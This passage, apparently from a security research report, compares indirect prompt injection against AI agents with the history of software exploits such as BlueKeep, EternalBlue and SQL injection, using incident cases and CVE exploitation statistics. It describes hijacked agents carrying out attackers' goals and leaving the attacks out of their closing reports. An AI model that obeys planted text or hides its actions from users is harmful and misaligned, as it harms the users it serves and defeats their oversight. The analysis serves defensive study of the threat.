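If injections like these worked 2% of the time and the deployed agent read each once, 32,000 of them would produce about 640 successes in a year. The real number could be much lower, because the company may have blocked many of the injections, or higher, because many users may have read the same page. The public record of incidents contains far fewer than 640 cases.

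### What incident reports leave out

The gap exists partly because almost nobody reports failed attacks. If an agent opens the wrong record and gives up, its user sees at most a slightly odd log entry. The Nx figures exist only because the attackers left their results where anyone could read them.

Successful attacks can also go unnoticed if the agent leaves them out of its closing message, as agents often did in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Real victims who depend on such messages may blame a lost file or a wrong payment on a colleague or on the agent's ordinary mistakes. Nobody knows how many agents are exposed to hostile text, or what permissions those agents have, so a count of incidents can't be converted into a rate.

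These gaps make incident reports especially bad at showing whether hijacked agents are becoming more competent. Suppose attackers hijack 1,000 agents and 10% of them complete the attack, and that half of the completed attacks become public but only 1% of the failed ones do. The public would hear about 50 successes and 9 failures, so 85% of the known attacks would have succeeded. If the completion rate then rose to 90%, the public would hear about 450 successes and one failure. The true completion rate would have risen ninefold, but the rate among known attacks would have risen only from 85% to nearly 100%.

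The jump from 50 known successes to 450 would certainly be noticed, but it would also occur if the agents did not change and attackers hijacked nine times as many of them. The only difference would be in the known failures, which would rise from 9 to 81 instead of falling to one. An analyst would therefore need reports of failed attacks to tell the two cases apart, and the real record has too few of them.

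More competent agents might also hide their attacks better, which could obscure the change altogether. If only 5% of completed attacks became public, the number of known successes would fall from 50 to 45 while the real number rose from 100 to 900.

### Too few cases to show a trend

In chronological order, the first three cases resemble the change that researchers saw in controlled tests. The prompt in Amazon Q never ran, the AI step in the Nx attack worked on about a quarter of the systems counted, and the hijacking at Cline succeeded completely. But three cases with different outcomes would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

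The reasons behind the outcomes don't fit the pattern either. A more capable model would not have fixed the syntax error in the Amazon Q attack. In the Nx attack, some of the agents that did nothing had refused. The sorting agent at Cline could do damage because of what its developers had connected it to. No case clearly shows an agent adopting an attacker's goal and then bungling it. Such failures were common in the tests of early 2025, and they may be missing from the public record because nobody reports them.

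There are therefore too few recorded cases to tell whether attacks on deployed agents have moved from failing to causing harm. The AI tool in the Binance case may not have been hijacked, though the harm was enormous. At Cline, there was a real hijacking, but it did little harm. In December 2025, Willison was waiting for a headline-grabbing case in which prompt injection clearly causes serious economic loss, and none has appeared yet.

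Luck protected the users of both Amazon Q and Cline. The Amazon Q attacker's code contained an error, and the Cline attacker installed a legitimate program when malware would have been just as easy. Neither a working defence nor the agent's incompetence prevented harm, so the next attacker could cause it without a better model, by writing correct code or installing malware.

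## How often and how fast software flaws come to be exploited

There have been too few incidents with hijacked agents to show how often a demonstrated attack becomes a reliable one, or how long that takes. Ordinary software has a much longer record. Publicly known flaws have had CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers since 1999, and several groups have tracked which ones attackers later used. Attackers have used only a few per cent of them, but when they do use one, they often start within days of its becoming public, and sometimes before a patch exists.

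### The dates in a flaw's life

A flaw begins when a developer releases faulty code. Later somebody discovers it and usually tells the developer, who writes a patch. Disclosure is when the flaw becomes public, typically with an entry in the CVE list. Somebody may publish a proof of concept, which may be turned into a weaponised exploit, or somebody may build an exploit in secret. The first known exploitation is the earliest attack detected and reported, so the true first attack may have come much earlier.

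The order of events in a flaw's history varies a great deal. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, a 2020 study, follows 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers exploited. The most common order fitted only 16% of them. For more than half, exploit code was already available when the flaw entered the CVE list.

No dataset has all these dates. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) records when public exploit code appeared. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, records how long a private group took to build its exploits. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's security company Mandiant, gives the latest value in a series on the time between a patch and the first known attack. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, counts the days until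 a flaw joins its own list of exploited flaws.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | Disclosure | Public exploit code | Those with public exploits |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private discovery | Fully working exploit | Those that one group exploited |
| Cyentia Institute | Disclosure or patch | First detected attack | Those that attackers exploited |
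| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Patch | First known exploitation | Those that attackers exploited |
| VulnCheck | Disclosure | Addition to VulnCheck's list | Those that attackers exploited |

Only Ablon and Bogart come close to measuring when a reliable exploit becomes available. The Cyentia Institute uses "exploit code" for both a bare proof of concept and a fully developed exploit.

A flaw's "time to exploit" depends as much on the starting date as on the end date. At Cline, the tampered release came 47 days after the researcher's private report but only eight days after the fix, and either number could be reported as the time to exploit.

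### Deciding that a flaw has been exploited

The best-known list of exploited flaws is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by CISA, the US cyber security agency, but it can list flaws well after attacks begin. For *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) ran about 300 short-lived servers at a time on Amazon's cloud for two years and recorded the unsolicited traffic sent to them. They saw attacks on 63 newly published flaws. In half of the cases they compared with CISA's catalogue, their servers had recorded exploitation more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw.

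Some exploited flaws are missing from CISA's catalogue. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of a medical records program that VulnCheck set up in seven countries. Five of the program's flaws received CVE numbers on 8 November 2026, and attackers began exploiting them within 24 hours. By early December, VulnCheck had added eight of the program's flaws to its own list and CISA had added none, so an analyst using CISA's catalogue would count all eight as unexploited.

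Sensor data can also mislead because sensors record attempted attacks, and the Cyentia Institute points out that the target may not have the software being attacked. Many sensors also can't detect attacks on a particular flaw until they have a signature, which describes what such an attack looks like. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) reports that for 17% of exploited flaws, sensors detected attacks on the day they received the signature. Some of those attacks had probably begun before the signature arrived.

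The dates of proofs of concept can also be wrong, because many supposed proofs of concept are not real ones. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups between January and mid-August 2026. Their most common reason for rejecting a page on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. Fake exploits written by AI have also become common for well-publicised flaws. A program that counted every such page would overcount proofs of concept and date some of them too early.

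### A median of two days and a mean of 91

Householder and colleagues searched two common public repositories for exploits of all 75,807 flaws given a CVE number over six years. They found exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. Among those, the median delay was two days and the mean was 91.

The two averages differ so much because a minority of exploits arrived very late. Suppose that 90 out of 100 exploits appear after two days and the other ten after 892 days. The median is then two days and the mean is 91, although no exploit appears anywhere near day 91. The real delays were surely more spread out, but if the faster half took at most two days, the slower half must have averaged at least 180 days to bring the mean up to 91.

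The mean and median delays cover only the about 4% of flaws that had a public exploit. The two-day figure can understate the time it takes to write an exploit, because a researcher who finds a flaw may write the code while the developer works on a patch, then publish it on the day the flaw becomes public. The mean also depends on the length of the study, since a six-year study can't include an exploit that appears in the tenth year. A longer study would raise the mean but barely change the median.

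### How long a working exploit takes to build

The RAND study is more useful for estimating how long exploits take to build. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws (flaws with no public patch) from a group they call BUSBY. The records cover 2002 to 2016 and, for 159 exploits, include both the day BUSBY's researchers found the flaw and the day the researchers had a fully working exploit.

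The median exploit took 22 days. About 31% took a week or less, 71% took a month or less, and 10% took more than 90 days. The quickest took one day and the slowest 955. Ablon and Bogart attribute the two longest delays, about two years and two and a half years, to reliability problems. One of these exploits kept working in the laboratory but not in real use.

These are calendar times, not hours of work. A researcher might put a difficult exploit aside for months until a customer asked for it. BUSBY's researchers were specialists who could reuse parts of earlier exploits, so a newcomer would probably take longer. All the data came from this one group, and Ablon and Bogart warn against applying their results to exploits of a different kind. The records include only exploits that BUSBY finished, so they don't show how often its researchers gave up on a flaw.

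Ablon and Bogart also estimate that the flaws behind BUSBY's exploits became public an average of 6.9 years after they were first discovered. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 6% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. Someone could therefore use a reliable exploit for years before its flaw received a CVE number and appeared on the public lists.

### Exploit code and the chance of an attack

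The two Cyentia studies connect published exploit code with attacks. Kenna Security, a company that helps organisations decide which flaws to patch first, commissioned them and supplied much of the data. Volume 7 covers 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, and attackers exploited 3.7%. Both figures include the 1.3% that had exploit code and were also exploited.

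Out of every 1,000 flaws, 65 had exploit code, and attackers exploited 13 of these, or 20%. The other 935 had no known exploit code, and attackers exploited 24 of them, or about 2.6%. Attackers were nearly eight times as likely to exploit a flaw if it had published code.

Volume 7 also repeats results for an older set of flaws, and the same calculation gives quite different percentages:

| Flaws published | Number | With exploit code | Exploited | Both | Exploited, if code exists | Exploited, if no code is known |
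|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2017 | 94,077 | 22.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 2017–2020 | 59,695 | 6.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 20% | 2.6% |

The fourfold rise from 5% to 20% reflects, at least partly, changes in the data, so it does not show that attackers had become four times better at using published code. Between the two studies, the Cyentia Institute added more sources of data on attacks, which raised the number of flaws known to be exploited. Many more organisations had also gained the right to issue CVE numbers, which added flaws for which nobody had written any code. In both periods, however, attackers were about seven or eight times as likely to exploit a flaw if code for it existed.

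That ratio doesn't prove that publishing code causes attacks, because researchers and attackers both focus on flaws in important, widely used software. The Cyentia Institute did find that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when code appeared before the patch, and that exploited flaws with published code saw almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without. But Mandiant's analysts found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. These results conflict less than they seem to, because attackers struck before there was a patch in 70% of Mandiant's cases, so they must often have had their own exploits. Published code would matter more to less skilled attackers, who account for much of the activity that network sensors detect.

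Attackers don't need public exploit code. Of every 1,000 flaws, 37 were exploited, and the Cyentia Institute found no public code for 24 of those.

### Why the time to exploit became negative

People most often cite Mandiant's mean time to exploit as a sign that attacks are speeding up. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative values mean that, on average, the first known exploitation came before the patch.

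A fall of 70 days in seven years is too large to dismiss, but several things besides faster attackers could have contributed to it. The mean combines flaws that attackers exploited before the patch with flaws they exploited afterwards. Suppose attacks on the first kind always come 20 days before the patch, and attacks on the second kind 20 days after it. If the share of the first kind rises from 30% to 70%, the mean falls from 8 days to −8, even though nobody builds an exploit any faster. Attackers preferring zero-day flaws could cause such a shift, as could defenders getting better at noticing them. Help Net Security's article on the 2023 data mentions both.

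Time to exploit is measured from the patch's release, so it also depends on how quickly developers work. If an attack begins on 1 March and the patch arrives on 8 March, the time to exploit is −7 days. If the developer needs two more weeks, it becomes −21 days, even though the attack began on the same day.

The exploitation dates are rough. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 analysis, explains that victims often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter. A date that imprecise can be off by more than the whole change from −1 to −7. Grouping flaws by the year they were disclosed, as Mandiant did for 2023, can also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it was, because the slowest attacks on those flaws haven't happened yet.

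More importantly, the series covers only exploited flaws. A flaw that nobody attacks has no date of first exploitation, so it can't be included in the average. Mandiant's five-day mean for 2023 is based on 138 exploited flaws and doesn't measure what share of the flaws disclosed that year were exploited.

The series also doesn't measure how long it takes to turn a proof of concept into a reliable exploit. Neither the patch nor the first known attack marks when that work began or ended. If attackers strike a week before the patch, they must already have had an exploit that worked at least once, but they could have spent three weeks or three years developing it. The first attack might also have used an exploit that usually failed.

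According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), the median time from a flaw's disclosure to CISA listing it as exploited fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025. Mandiant's series moved in the same direction, but Rapid7's median would also have fallen if CISA's staff had become quicker at adding flaws.

### Twice as many flaws in 2026

While delays were shrinking, the number of known flaws rose sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Even so, the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

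If 1.4% of flaws were exploited in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to about 1,400 because the total doubled. Defenders therefore had twice as many urgent flaws to find, and had to search through twice as many flaws to find them.

Cisco's security researchers at Talos report a smaller increase. They compared a 105% rise in published flaws with a 37% rise in additions to CISA's catalogue (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). By that measure, the exploited share fell by about a third. The two increases probably differ because VulnCheck lists flaws that CISA leaves out, as it did with the medical records program. Both lists show more exploited flaws than the year before.

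The share of published flaws that are exploited is an unreliable measure. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate this share, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. If they file thousands of trivial flaws, the share falls without making anyone safer.

Many of the flaws are also very new. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 published in the first eight months of 2026, so roughly 40% of the total by mid-November appeared after August, and attackers have had little time to use them. In the Cyentia Institute's data on flaws from 2019, it took six months after the patch for 90% of the exploited flaws to show up in attacks. The share exploited for 2026 will therefore rise as the newest flaws age, as it does for any recent year, but the rise should be larger this time because so many flaws were published late in the year.

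The same caution applies to flaws that AI discovered. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports, based on VulnCheck's research, that attackers had exploited about 1% of them by July. Most of the AI-discovered flaws had not been public for long.

### Combining the chance with the delay

The data answer two separate questions, whether attackers will ever exploit a flaw and how soon they will do it if they do. The chance of exploitation within t days of disclosure is the product of the two answers:

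P(exploited within t days) = P(ever exploited) × P(delay is at most t, given that it is exploited)

Statisticians call this a cure model because they use the same formula for diseases from which some patients recover and never relapse. Similarly, most software flaws are never exploited. EPSS, a public scoring system, can help estimate how likely a particular flaw is to be exploited.

Anyone who uses only the second factor will get wildly wrong answers. Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026 supply a good example, which Pogorelec (2026) reports under the headline *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. A hurried reader could take this to mean that a new flaw has a 71% chance of being under attack within a week. With VulnCheck's 1.4% as the first factor, the chance is about 1%. Out of 100,000 new flaws, attackers would exploit about 1,000 in the first week,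 not 71,000. (Rapid7 and VulnCheck don't define exploitation identically, but even a first factor three times as high would give only 3%.)

A flaw that goes a week without being attacked is less likely ever to be attacked. Of the 1,400 flaws in 100,000 that attackers will ever exploit, they exploit about 1,000 in the first week. That leaves about 400 among the other 99,000, so the chance that one of the remaining flaws will be exploited is 0.4%, down from 1.4%. Someone who thinks only about delays will wrongly conclude that an attack is overdue, and this mistake gets worse as time passes.

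Mandiant's average of −7 days likewise does not mean that attackers usually have a week's start on any patch. When Microsoft released fixes for 1,415 flaws in October 2026, attackers were known to have exploited one of them. In September, it was three out of 975.

The first factor depends on what one wants to predict. For a flaw with published exploit code, the 20% from Volume 7 is a better starting point than 1.4%. Nobody has directly measured the chance that a flaw is ever *weaponised*, so the exploited share has to stand in for it. This understates the chance to the extent that groups like BUSBY keep dependable weapons that nobody detects. The share also counts a single crude attempt as exploitation, which may overstate the chance by a lot. In the Cyentia Institute's data for 2019, attackers exploited 473 of more than 18,000 flaws, or about 2.6%, but attacks on only 6% of the 473, about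 28 flaws, reached more than one organisation in a hundred. Fewer than two flaws in every thousand therefore saw widespread attacks.

BUSBY's median of 22 days runs from private discovery to a working exploit, so it can't be combined with a probability measured from disclosure. To forecast when a published proof of concept will become a reliable exploit, an analyst would need data that none of these datasets provides. The data would have to follow a large set of proofs of concept from publication, record when each first worked reliably, and include those that never did.

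The two factors can also change independently. Suppose attackers weaponise 20 of 1,000 proofs of concept, after 60 days on average. If they speed up to five days, there will still be 20 weapons, but defenders will have less time to prepare for them. If they instead weaponise 200 of the 1,000 and still take 60 days on average, there will be ten times as many weapons.

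## Exploits that became dependable, exploits that did not, and what carries over to agents

Aggregate figures show how rarely attackers exploit a flaw, but not why one exploit becomes dependable within weeks while another remains a laboratory demonstration for years. Looking at individual exploits helps explain the difference, and security engineers already have a scale for comparing them.

### How engineers grade an exploit

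Metasploit is a toolkit of ready-made exploits, maintained by the security company Rapid7 and open-source volunteers. Security testers use it to check whether they can break into a system, and criminals use it too. The documentation from Metasploit gives every exploit one of seven ranks, from most to least reliable:

| Rank | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the target; SQL injection is an example |
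| Great | Detects the right kind of target by itself, or checks the software's version first |
| Good | Can't detect the target, but works on the most common set-up |
| Normal | Reliable, but only on a less common version that it can't dependably detect |
| Average | Generally unreliable, but works at least 50% of the time on common systems |
| Low | Works less than 50% of the time on common systems |
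| Manual | Works 15% of the time or less, or is useless until the user configures it |

Rapid7 (2009) described a setting that limits Metasploit's automated features to exploits of a chosen rank or better, which makes those features faster and less likely to crash the target. A tester can run an Excellent exploit against a thousand machines unattended, but a Manual one usually needs someone who knows the target.

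The scale combines how often an exploit works with what happens when it fails. In much ordinary software the two are linked, because an exploit that misjudges how a computer's memory is arranged will fail and crash the machine. That link doesn't hold for agents. The attacks that Evtimov and colleagues tried in early 2025 succeeded between 2% and 17% of the time, which would put them in the bottom two ranks, but the failed attempts didn't crash anything.

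### BlueKeep, which crashed its targets

On 14 May 2019, Microsoft patched a flaw, later known as BlueKeep, in the remote-access feature of older Windows versions. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) called it "wormable", meaning that malware could use it to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) cited reports that nearly a million vulnerable computers were connected directly to the internet. Microsoft acknowledged that malware might never use the flaw, but advised against betting on that.

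Microsoft supported this warning by citing EternalBlue, an earlier Windows exploit that criminals had used in a worldwide attack about two months after the patch. On the same timetable, a BlueKeep attack would have come by mid-July, but the first known one came in late October.

Metasploit's developers released the first public exploit on 6 September. Users had to enter details of the target by hand, and a wrong entry would crash the target, according to Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019). On server versions of Windows, the exploit worked only if a particular setting had been changed from its default. Rapid7 published the code partly to get volunteers to make it more reliable. The exploit joined the toolkit three weeks later but still needed manual configuration, according to Rapid7's *BlueKeep is Here* (2019). The published code, by Dillon, Hanson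 and colleagues, has the rank Manual, but that rank also covers exploits that merely need configuring, so it doesn't show how often this one worked.

Attackers used it anyway. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont had set up decoy computers around the world to catch BlueKeep attacks, and on 23 October they began to crash. He did not realise why until 2 November, by which time they had crashed 66 times, according to TechTarget. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) reports that the memory of a crashed decoy contained code matching the Metasploit exploit. On computers that did not crash, the attackers installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) concludes that the same people had probably run a similar mining campaign in September without BlueKeep and then added the exploit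 to their existing operation.

Sean Dillon, who had helped write the exploit, thought a patch for Meltdown, an unrelated processor flaw, had probably caused the crashes. He had never seen the problem because his test machines didn't have the patch (SecurityWeek, *BlueKeep Attacks Crash Systems Due to Meltdown Patch*). Under the pseudonym zerosum0x0 (2019), he called BlueKeep "fussy" in *Fixing Remote Windows Kernel Payloads to Bypass Meltdown KVA Shadow* and said it was decently reliable in the laboratory but "lackluster" in the field. He proposed a fix within days of the attacks becoming public.

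Of the exploits discussed here, the BlueKeep exploit is the closest match to the hijacked agents of early 2025, which also often started an attack and then bungled it. But BlueKeep's failures were much easier to see because they crashed the remote-access feature, while a hijacked agent that gets lost and gives up leaves no crash to count. Microsoft found that these crashes rose from 10 to 100 a day starting the day the exploit came out, nearly seven weeks before the first known attack. Testers trying the exploit may have caused some of them.

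Kryptos Logic found it curious that attackers had taken so long to weaponise such a well-known flaw. Its researchers suggested that attackers may have thought they had only one chance to use it on a large scale, and that nobody wanted to go first. Marcus Hutchins, who helped analyse the attacks, gave SecurityWeek a different explanation, that a worm would be "pointless and noisy" because an intruder who controls one server can do far more damage to a company's network with standard tools. About 700,000 computers were still vulnerable that November. BlueKeep also remained useful to patient attackers. *Kimsuky APT exploited BlueKeep RDP flaw* (Paganini, 2025) relays a finding that a group linked to North Korea had used it to get into some of its victims' systems, almost six years after the patch.

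### EternalBlue, which somebody else had already fixed

EternalBlue began as a secret tool of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which used it for more than five years. Early versions crashed so many targets that it was nicknamed "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* cites a Washington Post report that the agency's hackers at first needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The agency made the exploit more stable after a few years.

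Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, criminals used a modified version to spread WannaCry, ransomware that locked hundreds of thousands of computers and led hospitals to turn patients away. Other attackers had already infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries with one of the leaked tools before WannaCry appeared, according to Check Point's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

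The 28 days from leak to WannaCry are a poor measure of how long it takes to make an exploit dependable, because the NSA had already done most of that work over several years. The people who leaked and reused the exploit skipped this stage, which is where BlueKeep's attackers got stuck.

### SQL injection, which worked for years before it paid

SQL injection was dependable almost from the start, yet criminals took more than nine years to use it on a mass scale. eWeek's *An unpleasant anniversary* (2009) says the first public description is believed to be an article in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998. In that article, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, rain.forest.puppy (1998) wrote that a colleague had reported the problem to Microsoft, which had replied that it was not a problem.

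In April 2008, attackers used SQL injection to plant malicious code in more than half a million web pages, including United Nations and British government pages (Virus Bulletin, *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages*, 2008). A few weeks later, the operators of Asprox, a network of infected computers, gave it a tool that found vulnerable websites and attacked them automatically. The hacked sites then infected some of their visitors with Asprox, which gave the network more computers to attack from (The Register, *Botnet sics zombie soldiers on gimpy websites*, 2008). Patrik (2008), in *SQL Injection Attacks Becoming More Intense*, believed that more than one group was using such tools by then.

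IBM's security researchers saw 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009. Tom Cross, a manager at IBM, told eWeek that criminals had finally worked out how to make money from the attack on a broad scale. They planted code in legitimate websites that redirected visitors to pages built to infect their computers. The number of SQL injection flaws fell in the first half of 2009, so a growing supply of flaws can't explain the rise in events. Because automated tools can make thousands of attempts, the 120-fold rise doesn't mean there were 120 times as many victims.

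Microsoft could not fix this with a patch. Its June 2008 advisory explained that the attacks exploited websites whose developers had not followed secure coding practices, rather than a flaw in Microsoft's software (Microsoft, 2008). Each owner had to repair their own site, and many evidently didn't. In *LizaMoon Mass SQL-Injection Attack Infected at least 500k Websites*, Bambenek (2011) found nothing particularly new about how that attack worked, three years after the first wave and more than twelve years after the Phrack article.

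### Spectre and Rowhammer, which mostly stayed in the laboratory

Spectre and Rowhammer are flaws in hardware. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and a Spectre attack works out secret data from the traces those guesses leave. A Rowhammer attack accesses one part of a memory chip so quickly that data changes in the part next to it.

Researchers keep finding new ways to use both. *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DDR5, a recent type of memory with stronger protection against Rowhammer. To get past that protection, an attacker has to precisely track thousands of the chip's refresh operations. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* covers two teams that took over entire computers through the memory of their graphics cards. Both attacks required a protective feature to be off, which is the default. A later attack works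 even with the feature on, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026).

Spectre and related attacks have also worked on new targets. Researchers at VUSec used old processor flaws to steal a web server's secret key from a public cloud, and published their code. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) reports successful attacks on commercial chips that most people had considered too simple to be vulnerable.

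Criminals seem to have made little use of attacks such as Spectre and Rowhammer. phoenixNAP's *Meltdown and Spectre Explained*, an undated article by a hosting company, reports no confirmed attacks outside the laboratory. This is weak evidence, particularly because attacks that only read data leave few traces, but no well-known crime seems to have depended on Spectre or Rowhammer. These attacks usually require the attacker to be running a program on the victim's hardware already, and someone who can do that often has simpler ways to steal data.

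### What made the difference

Comparing BlueKeep with EternalBlue comes close to a natural experiment on reliability. Both involved Windows flaws that let malware spread without a user's help, and hundreds of thousands of computers remained exposed to each after the patch. But EternalBlue already worked well when it became public, while BlueKeep's first public exploit crashed many of its targets. WannaCry came 28 days after EternalBlue's release, while a modest mining campaign came 47 days after the BlueKeep exploit's. Reliability was surely part of the reason for the difference, though perhaps not all of it. If Hutchins was right, criminals in 2019 would have had little use for a worm even with a perfect exploit.

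SQL injection started slowly because it was unprofitable, not because it was difficult. A single small website was worth little to a criminal, and attacking sites one by one took time. Automated tools reduced the time each attack took, and infecting visitors made each site worth more, so attacks that had long been possible became profitable.

Spectre and Rowhammer have far more potential targets than the other two, since nearly every computer contains a processor and memory chips. Having so many targets was evidently not enough when the attacks required great skill and a stolen password often worked as well.

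These cases are famous and had sharply different outcomes, so they can't show how common each pattern is. They do show that a dependable exploit may go unused for years, and that attackers may use an undependable one if failure does them little harm.

### The supplier improves half of the attack

Making a software exploit dependable is the attacker's job, but an attacker who hijacks an agent has to do only part of that work. Somebody had to find out why BlueKeep crashed, and the NSA spent years on EternalBlue. With an agent, the attacker has to write planted text that gets the agent to take up the task, but the skill to carry it out comes from the company that develops the model. That is why newer Claude models finished more of the attacks they took up in the tests by Liao and colleagues, although the injections stayed the same.

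A new model can accidentally make a failing attack work, and it can do this for many attacks at once. Suppose researchers have published 200 attacks that fail only because agents get lost in a website's menus. A model that no longer gets lost could make most of them work on the day of its release. Ordinary software updates tend to have the opposite effect. The Meltdown patch, for example, apparently broke the BlueKeep exploit by accident, though the patch had nothing to do with BlueKeep. In the four software histories, people had to improve each exploit separately. Of the differences between agents and software, this one probably shortens the delay most.

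The same release can also make the model harder to hijack, as when Opus 4.6 recognised half of the injections. The attacker then has to write a better injection, test it and revise it, much as an exploit developer would. The history of software exploits is therefore a reasonable guide to how long it takes to overcome a model's resistance, but a poor guide to how long agents will keep bungling the attacks they begin.

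### Attacks that fail quietly

A software exploit's failure usually has a specific cause. Once an engineer removes that cause, the exploit should work on every machine of the same kind. An agent can respond differently to the same text from one run to the next, so a "dependable" attack on an agent has to mean one that succeeds at a steady rate.

An attacker with a single valuable target, such as one large company's payment agent, can't be sure the agent will obey on the day it's needed, however good the malicious text is. Such attacks will therefore take longer to become worthwhile.

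When an attack has many targets, the consequences of failure matter most. An exploit that works 15% of the time, the highest rate that alone qualifies it for Metasploit's Manual rank, might compromise 150 of 1,000 Windows computers and crash most of the rest. Any of those crashes could start an investigation like Beaumont's. An injection with the same success rate would hijack 150 of 1,000 agents, but most of the others would carry on working or stop with an unhelpful error. The NSA restricted its early use of EternalBlue because it caused crashes. A fraudster who sends out injections has less reason to be so careful, and can start at a success rate that would be too low for a software exploit.

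Failed attacks on agents may be easier to notice when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because every customer's text passes through them, including the failed injections. By looking for the same suspicious text arriving at hundreds of customers, the developer could spot a campaign that no single customer would recognise. How well this works depends on what the developer is allowed to inspect and keep, and an attacker can vary the text to avoid detection.

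### Updates that reach every customer

WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. About 700,000 computers were still vulnerable to BlueKeep nearly six months after Microsoft's patch, because each owner had to install it. If Microsoft could have updated every computer at once in March 2017, WannaCry would have had almost nothing to infect. The developer of a hosted model can change it for all its customers at once. This is the clearest way in which agents are safer than older software, and it should shorten the useful life of any particular attack.

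Patching helps less with AI agents than it did with BlueKeep and EternalBlue, where the patches removed the flaw completely. Developers have no such patch for indirect prompt injection. They can block a known text, or train the model to resist texts like it, but attackers can then write another. Some customers also stay on older versions of a model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can copy and run its files.

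A developer also can't fix what its customers have built. In 2008, Microsoft had to leave website owners to fix their own insecure sites, and firms that connect agents to their own systems are in much the same position as those owners. Changing the model would not have fixed the shared files that made Cline's sorting agent dangerous.

### An exploit written in plain language

The BlueKeep exploit needed a user who knew how the target's memory was laid out. Metasploit gives its higher ranks largely to exploits that can detect such details automatically. A capable agent routinely adapts in this way. When it encounters an unfamiliar accounting program, it reads the screen and looks for the right menu. Attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so people with little technical skill can write one or adapt someone else's.

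Attack texts can also work on models other than the ones they were written for, as the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues showed. That makes them easier to sell or share than an exploit that fits one version of one program. The software around the model still limits how well attacks transfer, as the replayed attacks in *INFUSE* showed. On balance, plain language shortens the delay, mostly because attackers can easily try many versions on many agents.

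### The closest precedent

The BlueKeep exploit was a good comparison for the agents of early 2025, because attacks on their users failed most often through the agents' own incompetence. The comparison is weaker now that the newest agents finish nearly every short attack they begin. Longer attacks may still fail as the BlueKeep exploit did, but developers will keep making agents better at long tasks without any help from attackers.

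SQL injection is a better comparison today. SQL injection and agent hijacking both work because a system treats someone else's text as commands. Neither has a single supplier who can repair every affected system, and both were publicly known long before criminals found a way to profit from them on a large scale. But website owners had a complete fix for SQL injection and often failed to use it, while firms that use agents can only restrict what a hijacked agent may do. This suggests that agent hijacking will remain a problem even longer than SQL injection has.

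The comparison with SQL injection does not extend to its nine-year delay. Indirect prompt injection has been public for nearly four years. At the same age, SQL injection was more than five years from its first attack on half a million pages, but criminals in 2002 had not yet built much of the business that later made such attacks profitable. Criminals today can already sell stolen passwords and collect ransoms, and some are developing injection tools. The remaining delay is mostly economic, and the jump from 5,000 to 600,000 events a day took little more than a year.

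A sudden outbreak like WannaCry is also possible. Somebody might privately find a text that hijacks a leading model most of the time, and then leak it. The agent would already be skilled enough to do the rest, so attackers would have almost no engineering left to do, and attacks could follow the leak within days. The model's developer could respond much faster than Windows users did in 2017, so the damage would depend on how much the hijacked agents could do before the developer acted.

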